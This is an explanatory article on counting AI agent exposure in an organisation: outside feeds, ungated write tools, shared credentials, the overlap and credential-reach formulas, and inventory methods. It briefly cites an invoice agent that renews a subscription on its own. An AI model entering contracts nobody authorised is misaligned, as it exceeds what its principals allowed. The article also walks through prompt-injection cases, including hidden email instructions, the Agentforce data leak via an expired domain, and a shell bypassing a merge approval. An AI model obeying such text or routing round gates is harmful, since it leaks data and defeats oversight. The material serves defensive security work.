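# Measuring how exposed an organisation's AI agents are: outside content, write tools and shared credentials

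## What is being counted, and why organisations count it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it change things in other software as well as write text. The term has no settled definition, as *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) notes. The paper comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, and treats an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal on someone's behalf. Organisations give agents jobs like answering customers or fixing code, and a large organisation may run hundreds of them.

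An agent's *exposure* is the ways outside parties can influence it, together with what it could then do. An organisation measures exposure by counting how many of its agents read text written by strangers, how many can change a record without anyone checking, and how many log in with the same keys. These counts show what a manipulated or mistaken agent could do, but not how often that happens.

### One agent and its parts

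An online shop might use an AI agent in its support department to read customers' emails, look up their orders and update the tickets in which staff track complaints. The agent's model can only take in text and produce more text. Software around the model, called the harness, does the rest. The harness fetches a new email, places it below the shop's standing instructions and sends the whole text, known as the *context*, to the model. If the model's reply contains a request to use a tool, such as one to mark ticket 4182 as resolved, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model writes its next reply. This repeats until a reply contains no tool request.

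To change a ticket, the tool has to log in with a credential, such as a key, a token or an account. The ticket system checks what the credential allows, but it cannot detect whether the model requested the change because the parcel arrived or because somebody fooled it. The credential may also permit more than the job requires, such as deleting tickets when the agent only needs to edit them.

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, according to the law firm Reed Smith. By May 2026 it had become the de facto standard, according to the US National Security Agency's guidance document *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). The AI application acts as a host and connects to *MCP servers*, programs that offer it tools and data (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol covers only this exchange, not what the application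 does with the results. It also cannot enforce consent, privacy or tool safety by itself, according to TechInformed's account of the specification. Whether a person has to approve a refund therefore depends on the people who built the host and the server, and two shops with identical MCP servers may have quite different exposure.

The support agent, with its instructions, tools and credentials, running in one environment, is one *deployed agent*. It counts once even if it handles a thousand emails in a thousand separate sessions. The shop's *fleet* is all the deployed agents it is responsible for. The inbox is an *outside feed*, a channel that puts outsiders' text or images into the agent's context. The ticket editor is a *write tool*, a tool that changes something or sends something out. A *gate* is a check independent of the agent, such as a manager's approval or a refund limit that the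 payment system enforces. A write tool is *ungated* if the agent can use it to completion without passing a gate.

### Prompt injection

Suppose a customer ends an email with an instruction, in white type on a white background, for the assistant to send the last twenty tickets to an address the customer supplies. A human clerk would not see the instruction, but the harness copies it into the model's context with the rest of the email, and the model may well follow it.

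*Prompt injection* occurs when an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. The programmer Simon Willison named it after SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) distinguishes it from jailbreaking, where users trick a model into embarrassing its vendor. He complains that developers who confuse the two tend to ignore prompt injection because they think it isn't their problem. The Frontier Model Forum's broader definition includes malicious input from the user, but exposure counts mostly concern instructions hidden in content.

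Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the database the command and the customer's text separately, so that nothing the customer types can become a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this fix doesn't work for language models. A model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens so far, including both a shop's instructions and a stranger's email, without the separation that a parameterised query provides.

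Developers wrap each stretch of text in tags that mark it as the developer's instructions, the user's request or a tool's output, and they train models to give these different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained simple classifiers to recognise the tag from the model's internal activations. Because only the tags differed, the classifiers could not learn to rely on the passage's style or content. When they then tested text that sounded like a user's request but was tagged as tool output, it registered mostly as user text. A command on a web page can therefore gain the user's authority if it sounds like something the user would write.

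There is also a mathematical argument that no amount of training will fix this completely. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider a detector that sees the model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to guess whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally likely, the best possible detector errs with probability

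$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{trusted}}, P_{\text{untrusted}})\bigr),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 when the two distributions of representations don't overlap at all and 0 when they coincide. Any overlap means some errors. At the model's input the overlap is certain, because the word "send" starts out as the same vector whoever wrote it. Deeper in the network, where the model settles on a tool call, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of deriving it, so the theorem is less sweeping than its title. Still, the overlap they assume is much like the one Ye and colleagues measured.

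The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it is consistent with a model that fails only once in a million emails. It also doesn't apply when something outside the model decides whether a tool may run. Many gates work this way, which is a good reason to count the write tools that lack a gate.

Other researchers reach similar conclusions with less formal arguments. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful but not a hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) classes most current separation methods as best-effort heuristics. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

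Models have become much harder to fool since then. Willison (2026) reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in a test Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs. The models ran in the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding agent, where an automatic check replaces most human approvals. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and also reported that, within weeks, the researcher Johann Rehberger got malicious code past auto mode using a booby-trapped file instead of a hidden instruction. Such tests help estimate how likely an injection is to work, but they provide little information about what happens after one does.

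David C describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged assistant that an outsider may always be able to trick into misusing its privileges. He advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that a prompt injection that causes little trouble in a tightly confined agent could leak data or alter systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials. An organisation can know which tools each agent holds, even though it may not know the chance of a successful injection to within a factor of a hundred.

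### Two rules of thumb

Most exposure counts are based on two short rules about which combinations of features are dangerous. Willison published the first, the "lethal trifecta", in June 2025. An agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The support agent already has the first two, since it sees customers' orders and reads their emails. A tool for sending replies would give it the third. Outgoing channels are easy to overlook because any tool that makes a web request can send data out. Even a tool that only loads an image can do this, with the stolen text included in the image's address. Willison advises removing one of the three features, even if the vendor sells filters.

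The trifecta covers only data theft. An email that gets the support agent to close every open complaint would harm the shop without stealing any data.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which appeared that October, widened the idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- (A) it can process untrustworthy inputs;
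- (B) it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- (C) it can change state, for example by editing a record, or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must not run without supervision, through human approval or some other reliable check. Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam telling it to forward the inbox to an attacker. The designer can block the attack by accepting mail only from trusted senders (which removes A), keeping the assistant away from real data (B), or having a person review each new message to a stranger before it is sent (C).

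Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe". Willison (2025) liked the rule but objected in *New prompt injection papers* that untrusted input together with the power to change state can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B was meant to include every sensitive system, so an agent without B could write only to places that don't matter, such as a sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

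Ayzenberg's reply preserves the rule, but if B covers every system that matters, nearly every write tool in a business involves B, and the choice of two out of three becomes a choice between A and C. The shop's ticket system matters to the shop, so its designers must either keep strangers' emails away from the agent or put a gate on the agent's edits. This is the reasoning behind the *overlap count*, the number of agents that have both an outside feed and an ungated write tool.

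Neither rule is a full defence. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security project OWASP, calls them helpful heuristics and points to research in which attacks worked with only two of the properties present, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026). Meta notes that its rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may blindly confirm a warning. An Anthropic study that Willison describes supports this last concern. Its 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. Human approval is a control, but an organisation that counts it as equal to a hard limit in the payment system underestimates its exposure.

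### Exposure, vulnerability, attack and incident

A case from September 2025 helps distinguish these terms. Salesforce's Agentforce, a product for building business agents, could read what visitors typed into a client company's web form. Researchers at Noma Security put instructions into such a form. When an employee later asked the agent about the entry, it placed customers' email addresses in the web address of an image, and loading the image sent them to the researchers' server. Salesforce allowed images only from listed domains, but Willison explains that one of those domains had expired and the researchers had registered it.

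The *exposure* was the combination of a form open to anyone, an agent that read it, and a way for data to leave. The expired domain was a *vulnerability*, a specific flaw that made the exposure usable. Filling in the form with hostile instructions was an *attack*. An *incident* requires actual harm to somebody, and Willison describes a demonstration by researchers. Salesforce repaired the list and added a control on outgoing links, which fixed the vulnerability and limited how data could leave. Neither repair changed the form, so the agent still received content from outside.

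Records of AI risk mix these categories, so readers have to check which one a number belongs to. The OECD's AI monitor filed OpenAI's December 2025 admission as a "hazard", meaning something that could plausibly lead to harm, in *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025). OWASP's yearly report on agents listed plausible threats in its 2025 edition, but the 2026 edition lists published flaws, vendors' advisories and breaches, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). The workflow platform n8n had the most security advisories in that report's table, with 57. Advisories don't measure a company's exposure, because they concern flaws found in a product. A company could run n8n with every known flaw patched and still be highly exposed if its agents can read strangers' mail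 and pay invoices unchecked.

### Why the fleet needs its own measure

The two rules apply to one agent at a time, and Meta's applies to one session at a time. Suppose the shop has a second agent, which reads the tickets every evening and issues refunds. Its owner, in the finance department, describes it as internal because it reads only the shop's own ticket system. The support agent's owner reports that it handles strangers' emails but can only edit tickets. Both owners are honest, but the support agent copies passages from emails into tickets, so a customer's hidden instruction can reach the refund agent through a ticket. The Frontier Model Forum warns that injected text can persist in an agent's memory, spread to other agents and resurface in later decisions.

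Shared credentials also connect agents. Suppose both agents log in through one account because whoever set up the second agent reused the existing account. That account must permit refunds because the finance agent needs them. An attacker who controls the support agent and can get the key can then issue refunds, even though nobody gave the support agent a refund tool. The *credential-reach count* includes such cases by adding to the overlap count every agent whose permissions can be reached through a credential held by an agent in that count.

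Existing identity systems do little to reveal the problem. The Forum points out that common login standards assume that software behaves predictably and that each login has a single identity behind it. Two agents sharing an account break the second assumption. Giving each agent its own account with narrow permissions would close the credential route without changing either agent's instructions, but neither owner has much reason to ask for this because the problem isn't visible in their own agent's settings.

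## Definitions and formulas for the main exposure counts

In the early 2000s, software companies wanted to know whether each new release was more secure than the last. The number of known bugs was a poor guide because it leaves out undiscovered bugs and counts minor and severe ones equally. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing, 2003) instead counts "attack opportunities", which are features that attackers are likely to use, such as an open network connection or an enabled guest account, whether or not anyone knows of a flaw in them. Together, these features make up the system's *attack surface*.

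### Attack surfaces in ordinary software

Michael Howard of Microsoft listed 17 such features in Windows, and Pincus and Wing added three more. Each instance of a feature adds a weight to the total. An open socket (a point where a program listens for network traffic) adds 1.0. A service (a program that runs in the background) adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs as administrator. Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server scored 598.3, which fell to 395.4 after the researchers applied a security checklist. The lower score is consistent with experience, since the Code Red worm did not affect machines locked down in this way.

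The weights came from expert judgement, and Howard and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the total. Sockets and user accounts are different units, so their sum has no clear meaning. A system with fifty open sockets and no weak file permissions can score about the same as one with fifty weak file permissions and no open sockets, though the two need different repairs. The sum also ignores interactions. A socket opened by an administrator's service is more dangerous than one opened by an ordinary program, but both add 1.0. Howard and colleagues recommend comparing one class of feature at a time, and only between similar systems.

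Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, tried the method on four versions of Linux. They found fourteen kinds of feature in past security bulletins but no systematic way to weight them, so they replaced the expert's list with a definition. A system's attack surface is the triple

$$\langle M, C, I \rangle,$$

where $M$ is the set of methods (pieces of the program) that take data in from outside or send it out, $C$ is the set of channels, such as sockets, and $I$ is the set of stored items that both the system and an attacker can use, such as a shared file. A method belongs to $M$ even if it gets outside data second-hand, from another method that received it. The definition is recursive, so it follows the data however often the program passes it on.

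Each item then contributes according to the ratio of its damage potential to the attacker's effort. For a method, damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, and effort depends on the access rights an attacker must acquire before using it. A method that runs with full administrator rights and that anyone on the network can call therefore contributes a lot.

Manadhata and Wing also prove that a larger surface allows more attacks, other things being equal. Suppose system A has everything in B's surface and one more method. Any sequence of actions that could attack B could also attack A, and at least one more sequence uses the extra method. The theorem doesn't rank two systems that each have something the other lacks. A large surface implies that an attacker can exploit whatever vulnerabilities exist with less effort and more damage but, as they point out, it doesn't imply that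 there are many vulnerabilities.

### What carries over to agents

Much of this applies directly to agents. Tools resemble methods that run with privileges, an inbox is a channel, and a shared document is a stored item that outsiders may be able to write to. In a counterpart to the theorem, giving an agent another feed, ungated write tool or credential can raise the overlap and credential-reach counts but never lower them.

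The effort half of the ratio is harder to apply to AI agents. A stranger can email a support agent without any access rights, so the only effort left is finding words that fool the model. That effort can change with every model release, so an organisation can't determine it from its own configuration. Exposure counts still measure potential damage, but for effort they record only whether outsiders can get text to the agent.

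Another difference is what counts as running a program. Howard and colleagues call an infected email a carrier and the software that executes its contents an eval function. In their terms, switching off macros removes the eval function for one type of data, so a malicious macro in a document can no longer run. A language model may act on instructions in any text it reads, and it has no equivalent setting to switch off. The designer therefore has to keep the text away from the model or limit what the model can do after reading it.

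The older theory also treats an attack as the use of a vulnerability, which Howard and colleagues define as a difference between a system's actual and intended behaviour. But an agent can do damage while every component around it works as designed. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may both be allowed, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract.

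An agent needs only an ungated write tool to do harm by mistake. For an attacker to cause harm by manipulating the agent, the attacker's text must also reach it. An organisation should therefore count agents with ungated write tools separately, even though the overlap count is the better guide to prompt injection exposure.

### Reachable surface, blast radius and completed effect

OpenAI's August 2026 guide defines three terms for assessing a deployment. The *reachable surface* is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The *effective blast radius* is the harm that is still possible with security controls in force. The *maximum completed effect* is the most serious result the agent can cause before it must wait for a decision it doesn't control.

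Suppose an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies, and a member of staff approves each reply. The agent's reachable surface is broad because it includes sensitive records and an outgoing message. The approval limits what the agent can do by sending replies. But as OpenAI points out, the agent has still read the records, and the data might leave by another permitted path. The blast radius therefore depends on every route by which data can leave the agent, including routes that nobody considered a way of sending it.

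These notions describe quantities of harm without giving a unit for them, and the most serious result would be hard to quantify for each of several hundred agents. Exposure counts are a crude substitute. The full list of an agent's tools and credentials describes part of its reachable surface. The write tools on that list that aren't gated can complete an effect unchecked, but in a count of them, a tool that can misfile a ticket counts the same as one that can empty a bank account.

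The exposure counts cover what an agent could do, while other security measures cover what it actually does. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, define several of these other measures that an organisation can compute from traces, the step-by-step records of an agent's runs. One is the out-of-role action rate, the fraction of an agent's actions that its contract doesn't permit. An agent with a rate of zero over a year may have met no attacker, and it adds as much to the exposure counts as an agent that misbehaves weekly.

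### Outside feeds

The indicator $F(a)$ equals 1 if agent $a$ is outside-fed, meaning that it has at least one outside feed, and 0 otherwise. An agent's owner usually thinks of the inbox but may well forget other channels. *Agentao* (2026), a paper on software for running agents under explicit policies, lists user prompts, documents, web pages, tool responses, plugins, protocol servers, code repositories and other agents as possible sources of hostile input.

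For each channel, the owner should ask who could have written the text, which matters much more than where it is stored. A shared folder on the company's own server is an outside feed if staff save suppliers' documents there and the agent reads them. A memory that persists between sessions is an outside feed if the agent can write notes to it after reading a stranger's email, because the stranger's words may come back weeks later in a session that involves no email. OpenAI's guide lists this as memory poisoning and warns that the harmful influence can persist across tasks or users.

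Another agent's output needs the same treatment. The shop's refund agent never opens an email, but it is outside-fed because it reads customers' words in the tickets. It is like Manadhata and Wing's methods that receive data second-hand. An instruction might survive even if the support agent summarised those words instead of copying them. A cautious count therefore treats whatever an outside-fed agent writes as outside text, unless the format has no room for an instruction, as with a date or one of five status codes.

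A filter changes $F$ only if it sorts text by who wrote it. Meta describes an internal coding agent whose designers use "author-lineage" to filter every source that enters its context, with human review for material the filter wrongly blocks. If this filter works, $F = 0$. A filter that looks for suspicious wording leaves $F$ unchanged, because any outsiders' text it doesn't flag still reaches the agent.

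It makes sense to set $F(a) = 1$ only where outsiders can get text to the agent without first breaking into anything. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include among their adversaries someone who takes over a service the agent relies on, such as an email account, and sends instructions through a channel that looks legitimate. This can happen, but counting it would make practically every agent outside-fed, and $F$ would then be of little use for telling agents apart.

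### Write tools

If agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an organisation can use the tools' labels to start separating those that write from those that only read. In a March 2026 post, the protocol's maintainers describe how a server can mark a tool as read-only, destructive or "open-world", meaning that it deals with outside parties. Software should assume by default that an unlabelled tool writes, is destructive and deals with outside parties. Many servers ship without labels, and the labels are only hints, so a tool marked read-only may still delete files. An organisation can draft its list of write tools from the labels on servers it wrote itself, but it has to check what the tools on other people's servers actually do.

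A tool that fetches web pages counts as a write tool because its requests can carry data out, even though it alters no record and most people would call it a read tool.

Some designs can turn page-fetching back into plain reading. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes a setting in which the browser reads only cached pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Meta suggests that a travel assistant should open only addresses that trusted sources returned, never ones the agent composed. Neither design keeps hostile text out, and OpenAI's help page for Lockdown Mode warns that an injection can still arrive in a cached page or an uploaded file. The agent therefore still counts as outside-fed, but it has one fewer write tool.

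A shell, which lets an agent run commands on a computer, is one tool that can do the work of hundreds. It can edit files, call other programs and send data anywhere the network allows. The protocol's maintainers describe a demonstration in which a malicious calendar entry led to data theft through a tool for running code, and they consider that tool essential to the attack. A shell counts as a write tool unless a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) stops it from changing or sending anything that matters.

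People disagree more about whether drafts and small edits count as writes than about whether shells do. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, had two people label a set of tools as low, medium or high risk, based on whether an action is reversible, whether outsiders can observe it and whether it transfers value. The labellers disagreed over a tool that creates a draft, and over one that updates a calendar event, since the event might be a legal deadline. Iyer and Suresh Babu took the higher label each time, reasoning that an unnecessary label adds one extra check, whereas a missing one can leave a dangerous tool open. The same rule works for a yes-or-no count, in which any doubtful tool counts as a write tool.

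Let $W(a)$ be the number of ungated write tools that agent $a$ has. This number depends on how developers group operations into tools. One developer may offer a single "manage ticket" tool with ten operations, while another offers ten separate tools that together do the same things. Even a shell adds only 1 to $W(a)$, the same as a tool that can only add a tag to a ticket. Splitting one ungated tool into ten doesn't change the overlap count, which uses only whether $W(a)$ is at least 1.

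Weights would distinguish the shell from the tag. Iyer and Suresh Babu give a low-risk tool 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4, so a single bank transfer outweighs two reversible edits. They say 4 is the smallest whole number that achieves this, but 3 would too. They report that 3 and 5 give the same results once another setting is adjusted to compensate, so the order of the weights matters more than the exact number. As with Howard's weights for Windows, a weighted total can help compare two versions of one agent, but it shouldn't replace the plain counts.

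### Gates

A gate has to be independent of the agent, so a prompt instruction such as "never issue a refund without asking a manager" doesn't count. A customer's email may cause the model to ignore it. OpenAI's guide calls instructions alone a weak defence. It also separates enforced controls from advisory checks, such as a second model that reviews an action and recommends escalation. If the refund goes through regardless of the recommendation, the tool is ungated. The protocol's labels aren't gates either, as its maintainers say.

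To count as a gate, a check must also cover every route from the agent to the effect. For example, a coding agent's harness might require a person to confirm each use of the "merge" tool. If the agent also has a shell and can read the key that the merge tool uses, it could send the merge request from the shell without triggering the confirmation. It couldn't bypass the check this way if the code repository itself blocked merges without a second person's approval. OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, which is also a good test for deciding which gates to count.

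For the count, an approval qualifies as a gate only if outside text can't produce it. Iyer and Suresh Babu study a system that hides a risky tool until the required authorisation is on record, such as a confirmed recipient for an email. They show that the protection depends entirely on who can create that record. Text in an email can't unlock the tool when a user's click or a verified database entry creates the record, but the protection fails when the software lets that text set "recipient confirmed".

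A spending limit is a gate when the target system enforces it, but a limit on each payment may not be enough without a limit on the total. For example, a payment system may let refunds under £50 through and send larger ones to a manager. With no cap on the number of small refunds, a manipulated agent could issue ten thousand of them, and its maximum completed effect would be about £500,000. A cautious count treats that tool as ungated. With a daily cap of £500, the tool is gated, and the inventory should record the cap beside it because the agent could still pay out that much each day.

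### Credentials

Let $C(a)$ be the set of credentials that agent $a$ uses. A credential is *shared* if two or more deployed agents use it. In the simplest case, two agents' settings contain the same key. An administrator may also issue two different keys for a single service account (an account for software instead of a person). These keys look unrelated in a list, but both give access to the same account with the same permissions, so $C(a)$ should record the account behind each key as well as the key.

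Some agents run under an employee's login. If an employee sets up two agents this way, both can do whatever the employee can do, which is probably far more than either agent's task requires, and the logs show only the employee. The login counts as a shared credential because two agents use it. If only one agent used it, it would not count as shared, but the agent would still have excessive permissions. OpenAI's guide advises organisations not to treat agents' identities as synonymous with those of staff, and not to use long-lived or shared credentials.

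Short-lived tokens can hide shared accounts. A credential broker, a service that hands out temporary access, may give two agents a fresh token every few minutes, so no two tokens ever match and an inventory of token strings can't show whether the agents share an account. They do if both can request tokens with the same permissions from the same account, but not if the broker limits each token to one agent's task.

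Two agents can also use separate accounts that both permit changes to the same payroll table. Either agent could then corrupt the other's data, even though they share no credential. Credential reach measures only whether permissions given to one agent are available through a credential that another agent holds, so it does not measure overlapping permissions in themselves.

### The formulas

With these definitions, the set of agents in the overlap is

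$$\mathcal{J} = \{a : F(a) = 1 \ \text{and}\ W(a) \ge 1\},$$

and the overlap count $J$ is the number of agents in $\mathcal{J}$. Howard's sum for Windows missed the interaction between a socket and the service behind it. $J$ counts an interaction directly, since an agent adds nothing until it has both features. The protocol's maintainers make a similar point about tools, which is that a tool for searching emails is neither safe nor dangerous until one knows what else the agent has.

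The credential-reach count is

$$R = \bigl|\{b : b \in \mathcal{J} \ \text{or}\ C(b) \cap C(a) \neq \emptyset \ \text{for some}\ a \in \mathcal{J}\}\bigr|.$$

$R$ is the number of agents that are in the overlap $\mathcal{J}$ or share a credential with an agent in it. Agents in $\mathcal{J}$ count whether or not they share a credential, so $R$ is never smaller than $J$.

Iyer and Suresh Babu define a similar measure for single agents, "unauthorised exposure", as the number of risky tools visible to an agent at a given step without the required authorisation. This number can change between steps as approvals arrive, whereas $W(a)$ stays fixed until somebody changes the configuration, so $W(a)$ is easier to collect for a whole fleet.

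### A fleet of eight agents

The following fleet is invented, and small enough to check by hand.

| Agent | Outside-fed, $F$ | Ungated write tools, $W$ | Gated write tools | Credential | In overlap | In credential reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 support | 1 | 2 | 1 | K1 | yes | yes |
| A2 web research | 1 | 0 | 0 | K2 | no | no |
| A3 invoices | 1 | 1 | 1 | K1 | yes | yes |
| A4 HR | 0 | 1 | 0 | K1 | no | yes |
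| A5 coding | 1 | 1 | 1 | K3 | yes | yes |
| A6 reports | 0 | 0 | 0 | K4 | no | no |
| A7 marketing | 0 | 1 | 0 | K5 | no | no |
| A8 IT operations | 0 | 2 | 0 | K3 | no | yes |

Four of the eight agents are outside-fed. The eight agents have 11 write tools in total, of which 8 are ungated, and six agents have at least one ungated write tool. Three agents share credential K1, and two share K3. A1, A3 and A5 are outside-fed and have ungated write tools, so $J = 3$. Sharing K1 adds A4 and sharing K3 adds A8, so $R = 5$.

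It is tempting to skip the agent-by-agent work and estimate $J$ from the separate totals, four outside-fed agents and six with ungated write tools. But those totals leave room for several answers. Only two agents lack an ungated write tool. Even if both of them were outside-fed, the other two outside-fed agents would still have to come from the six, so $J$ is at least 2. It can't exceed 4, because only four agents are outside-fed. In general, for a fleet of $N$ agents with $N_F$ outside-fed and $N_W$ holding an ungated write tool,

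$$\max(0,\ N_F + N_W - N) \;\le\; J \;\le\; \min(N_F,\ N_W).$$

For 400 agents in the same proportions, $J$ could be anywhere from 100 to 200.

Multiplying the shares gives $8 \times \tfrac{4}{8} \times \tfrac{6}{8} = 3$, which happens to be right here, but the result would still be 3 if the true overlap were 2 or 4. The calculation assumes that agents with an outside feed are no more or less likely than other agents to have write tools. In a real company they are probably more likely to have them, since an agent that reads customers' messages is often there to act on them. The only reliable method is to record both features for each agent and count the agents that have both.

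The number of shared credentials is an even weaker guide to $R$. With $J = 3$ and two shared credentials, $R$ could be 3 if only agents outside the overlap shared them, or 8 if A1 shared one of them with every agent outside the overlap.

Adding the counts into a single exposure score would bring back the problem that Howard and colleagues found. If feeds and tools were added together, a fleet of eight outside-fed agents with no write tools would score 8, and so would a fleet of four agents that each have an outside feed and one ungated write tool. But $J$ is 0 for the first fleet and 4 for the second. Percentages can also mislead. If the company added eight harmless report-writing agents, each with its own key, the overlap would fall from 3 in 8 to 3 in 16 without anything becoming safer.

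The counts also depend on how hard cases are classified. A2 has no write tools because, in this example, its browser reads only cached pages. If the browser could request any address, A2 would join the overlap, and the counts would rise to $J = 4$ and $R = 6$. If instead the HR agent, A4, read job applicants' CVs, it would be outside-fed and $J$ would again be 4, but $R$ would stay at 5 because it already includes A4 through K1. Two careful people could easily disagree by one on a fleet of eight, so an organisation that wants to compare its counts from year to year has to record how it classified such cases and classify them the same way each time.

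$R$ is an upper bound on what an attacker could reach through credentials, because it assumes that an ungated tool can use everything its credential permits. K1 must permit changes to HR records, since A4 needs to make them. But suppose A1's two ungated tools can only edit tickets and send replies, and the program behind them hides the key from the agent. Even an attacker with complete control of A1 could then do only those two things. A3 also holds K1, so its ungated tools would have to be similarly limited to keep A4's permissions out of reach. If either agent had a shell that could read the key, the attacker could change HR records. The number of agents whose permissions an attacker could actually reach through credentials is therefore between 3 and 5, and narrowing it down requires checking what each ungated tool on A1, A3 and A5 can do with its key.

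## Building the inventory and estimating the agents it misses

The counts for the fleet of eight assumed a complete list of agents. A real organisation has to compile that list, and every count will leave out any agent the list misses. *Inventory coverage* is the share of running agents that the list contains. The organisation has to estimate this share too, because nobody knows the true number of agents.

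Official guidance recommends an inventory but leaves much of the method open. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others, advises developers to give each agent its own cryptographic identity. They should keep these identities in a trusted registry and periodically compare it with the agents actually running. Systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry. This makes the registry partly self-correcting, because the owner of an unlisted agent will soon ask why it has stopped working. But it doesn't catch an agent that uses an employee's login, because that login is valid.

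The US standards institute, NIST, is still working out what an agent's identity should contain. In a February draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked readers how organisations might identify agents and which metadata is essential. In October it published ten principles, summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, every agent should have its own identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet the principles, and it has yet to publish its detailed practice guide.

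### Where to look for agents

**Platform registries.** Many companies build agents on a platform such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio, where staff can assemble one with little or no code. The platform has to store each agent's configuration to run it, so its registry is the best source for agents built there. A February 2026 Microsoft post describes an inventory that shows administrators all the agents on its platform in near real time, with their owners and usage. The inventory includes agents that nobody has used for weeks, which belong on the list because a published agent can still be called. The registry omits agents that developers wrote in Python or that run on another vendor's platform.

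Identity and token logs record which accounts logged in and which tokens they requested. They can reveal agents from any platform, as long as the agents log in to a company system. Because the logs list accounts rather than agents, the shop's support and refund agents, which share an account, look like one agent. The logs also hide agents that run on their maker's login. Microsoft says makers often allow this for convenience during testing and leave it in place after publishing. Identity logs are therefore least reliable for agents with shared credentials, the agents that the credential-reach count depends on.

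**Configuration files.** An application that uses MCP usually keeps a file listing the servers it connects to. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner that reads nine formats of these files, including those of Claude Desktop, VS Code and Cursor, as well as agents' Python code. In a test on 22 samples containing 42 known flaws, the scanner found 40 and raised six false alarms. Both flaws it missed were in a sample of TypeScript and Markdown, and the scanner mainly targets Python.

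That is a good result on a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built themselves, but it measures only how many flaws the scanner finds in the files it receives. Coverage depends on how many of the company's agents have a file in a place that somebody scans. A file can remain after its agent stops running, so a scan may list agents that are no longer in use. A file may also name a server without listing its tools, which the server provides only when a program connects. Zhang and colleagues provide a separate command that connects to a running server and lists its tools without using any.

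Some companies send all their requests to language models through a gateway, a server that checks and records them. A request normally includes descriptions of the tools the model may call, so a company can use the gateway's records to tell an agent from a chatbot and see which tools the agent has. Ordinary network logs may show only that a laptop contacted a model provider, which also happens when an employee uses a chatbot. Neither kind of record covers an agent that runs entirely on a vendor's servers, because its requests to the model never cross the company's network. OpenAI advises security teams to find out what evidence the vendor can supply in such cases.

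Invoices and expense claims can point to vendor-hosted agents. The security team can use a bill for a customer-service product to work out whom to ask, but the bill may not show whether staff have set up one agent or thirty. Purchasing records also leave out free software and agents that a vendor has added to a product the company already pays for.

Owners' declarations can cover what logs mostly don't, such as what an agent is for, who writes the documents it reads, and whether the manager who approves its refunds ever looks at them. But people forget agents, and some owners don't declare theirs because they think of it as a "workflow". In SC Media's *Who owns the agent?*, a product director at the identity-security vendor Saviynt says companies typically don't name an accountable owner because everyone wants to move fast. This is plausible, though Saviynt sells a remedy. How an organisation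 asks may also matter. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work push people towards less governed tools, and a declaration form that leads to a month's delay would probably do the same.

### Merging the records

These sources label the same agent differently, so adding up their records would count it several times. The shop's platform may list it as "Support-Prod", while the identity logs show a service account, the gateway shows a key and the finance department has an invoice.

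The safest way to merge records from different sources is to start with the identifiers they share. The platform's entry may name the service account, which links it to the identity logs, and a configuration file may name the key that appears at the gateway. Where records share no identifier, the team can compare the machine, the tools and the hours of activity, and have a person decide the doubtful cases. The merged record should list the sources in which the agent appeared, so that a reviewer can undo a bad merge and the team can later estimate coverage.

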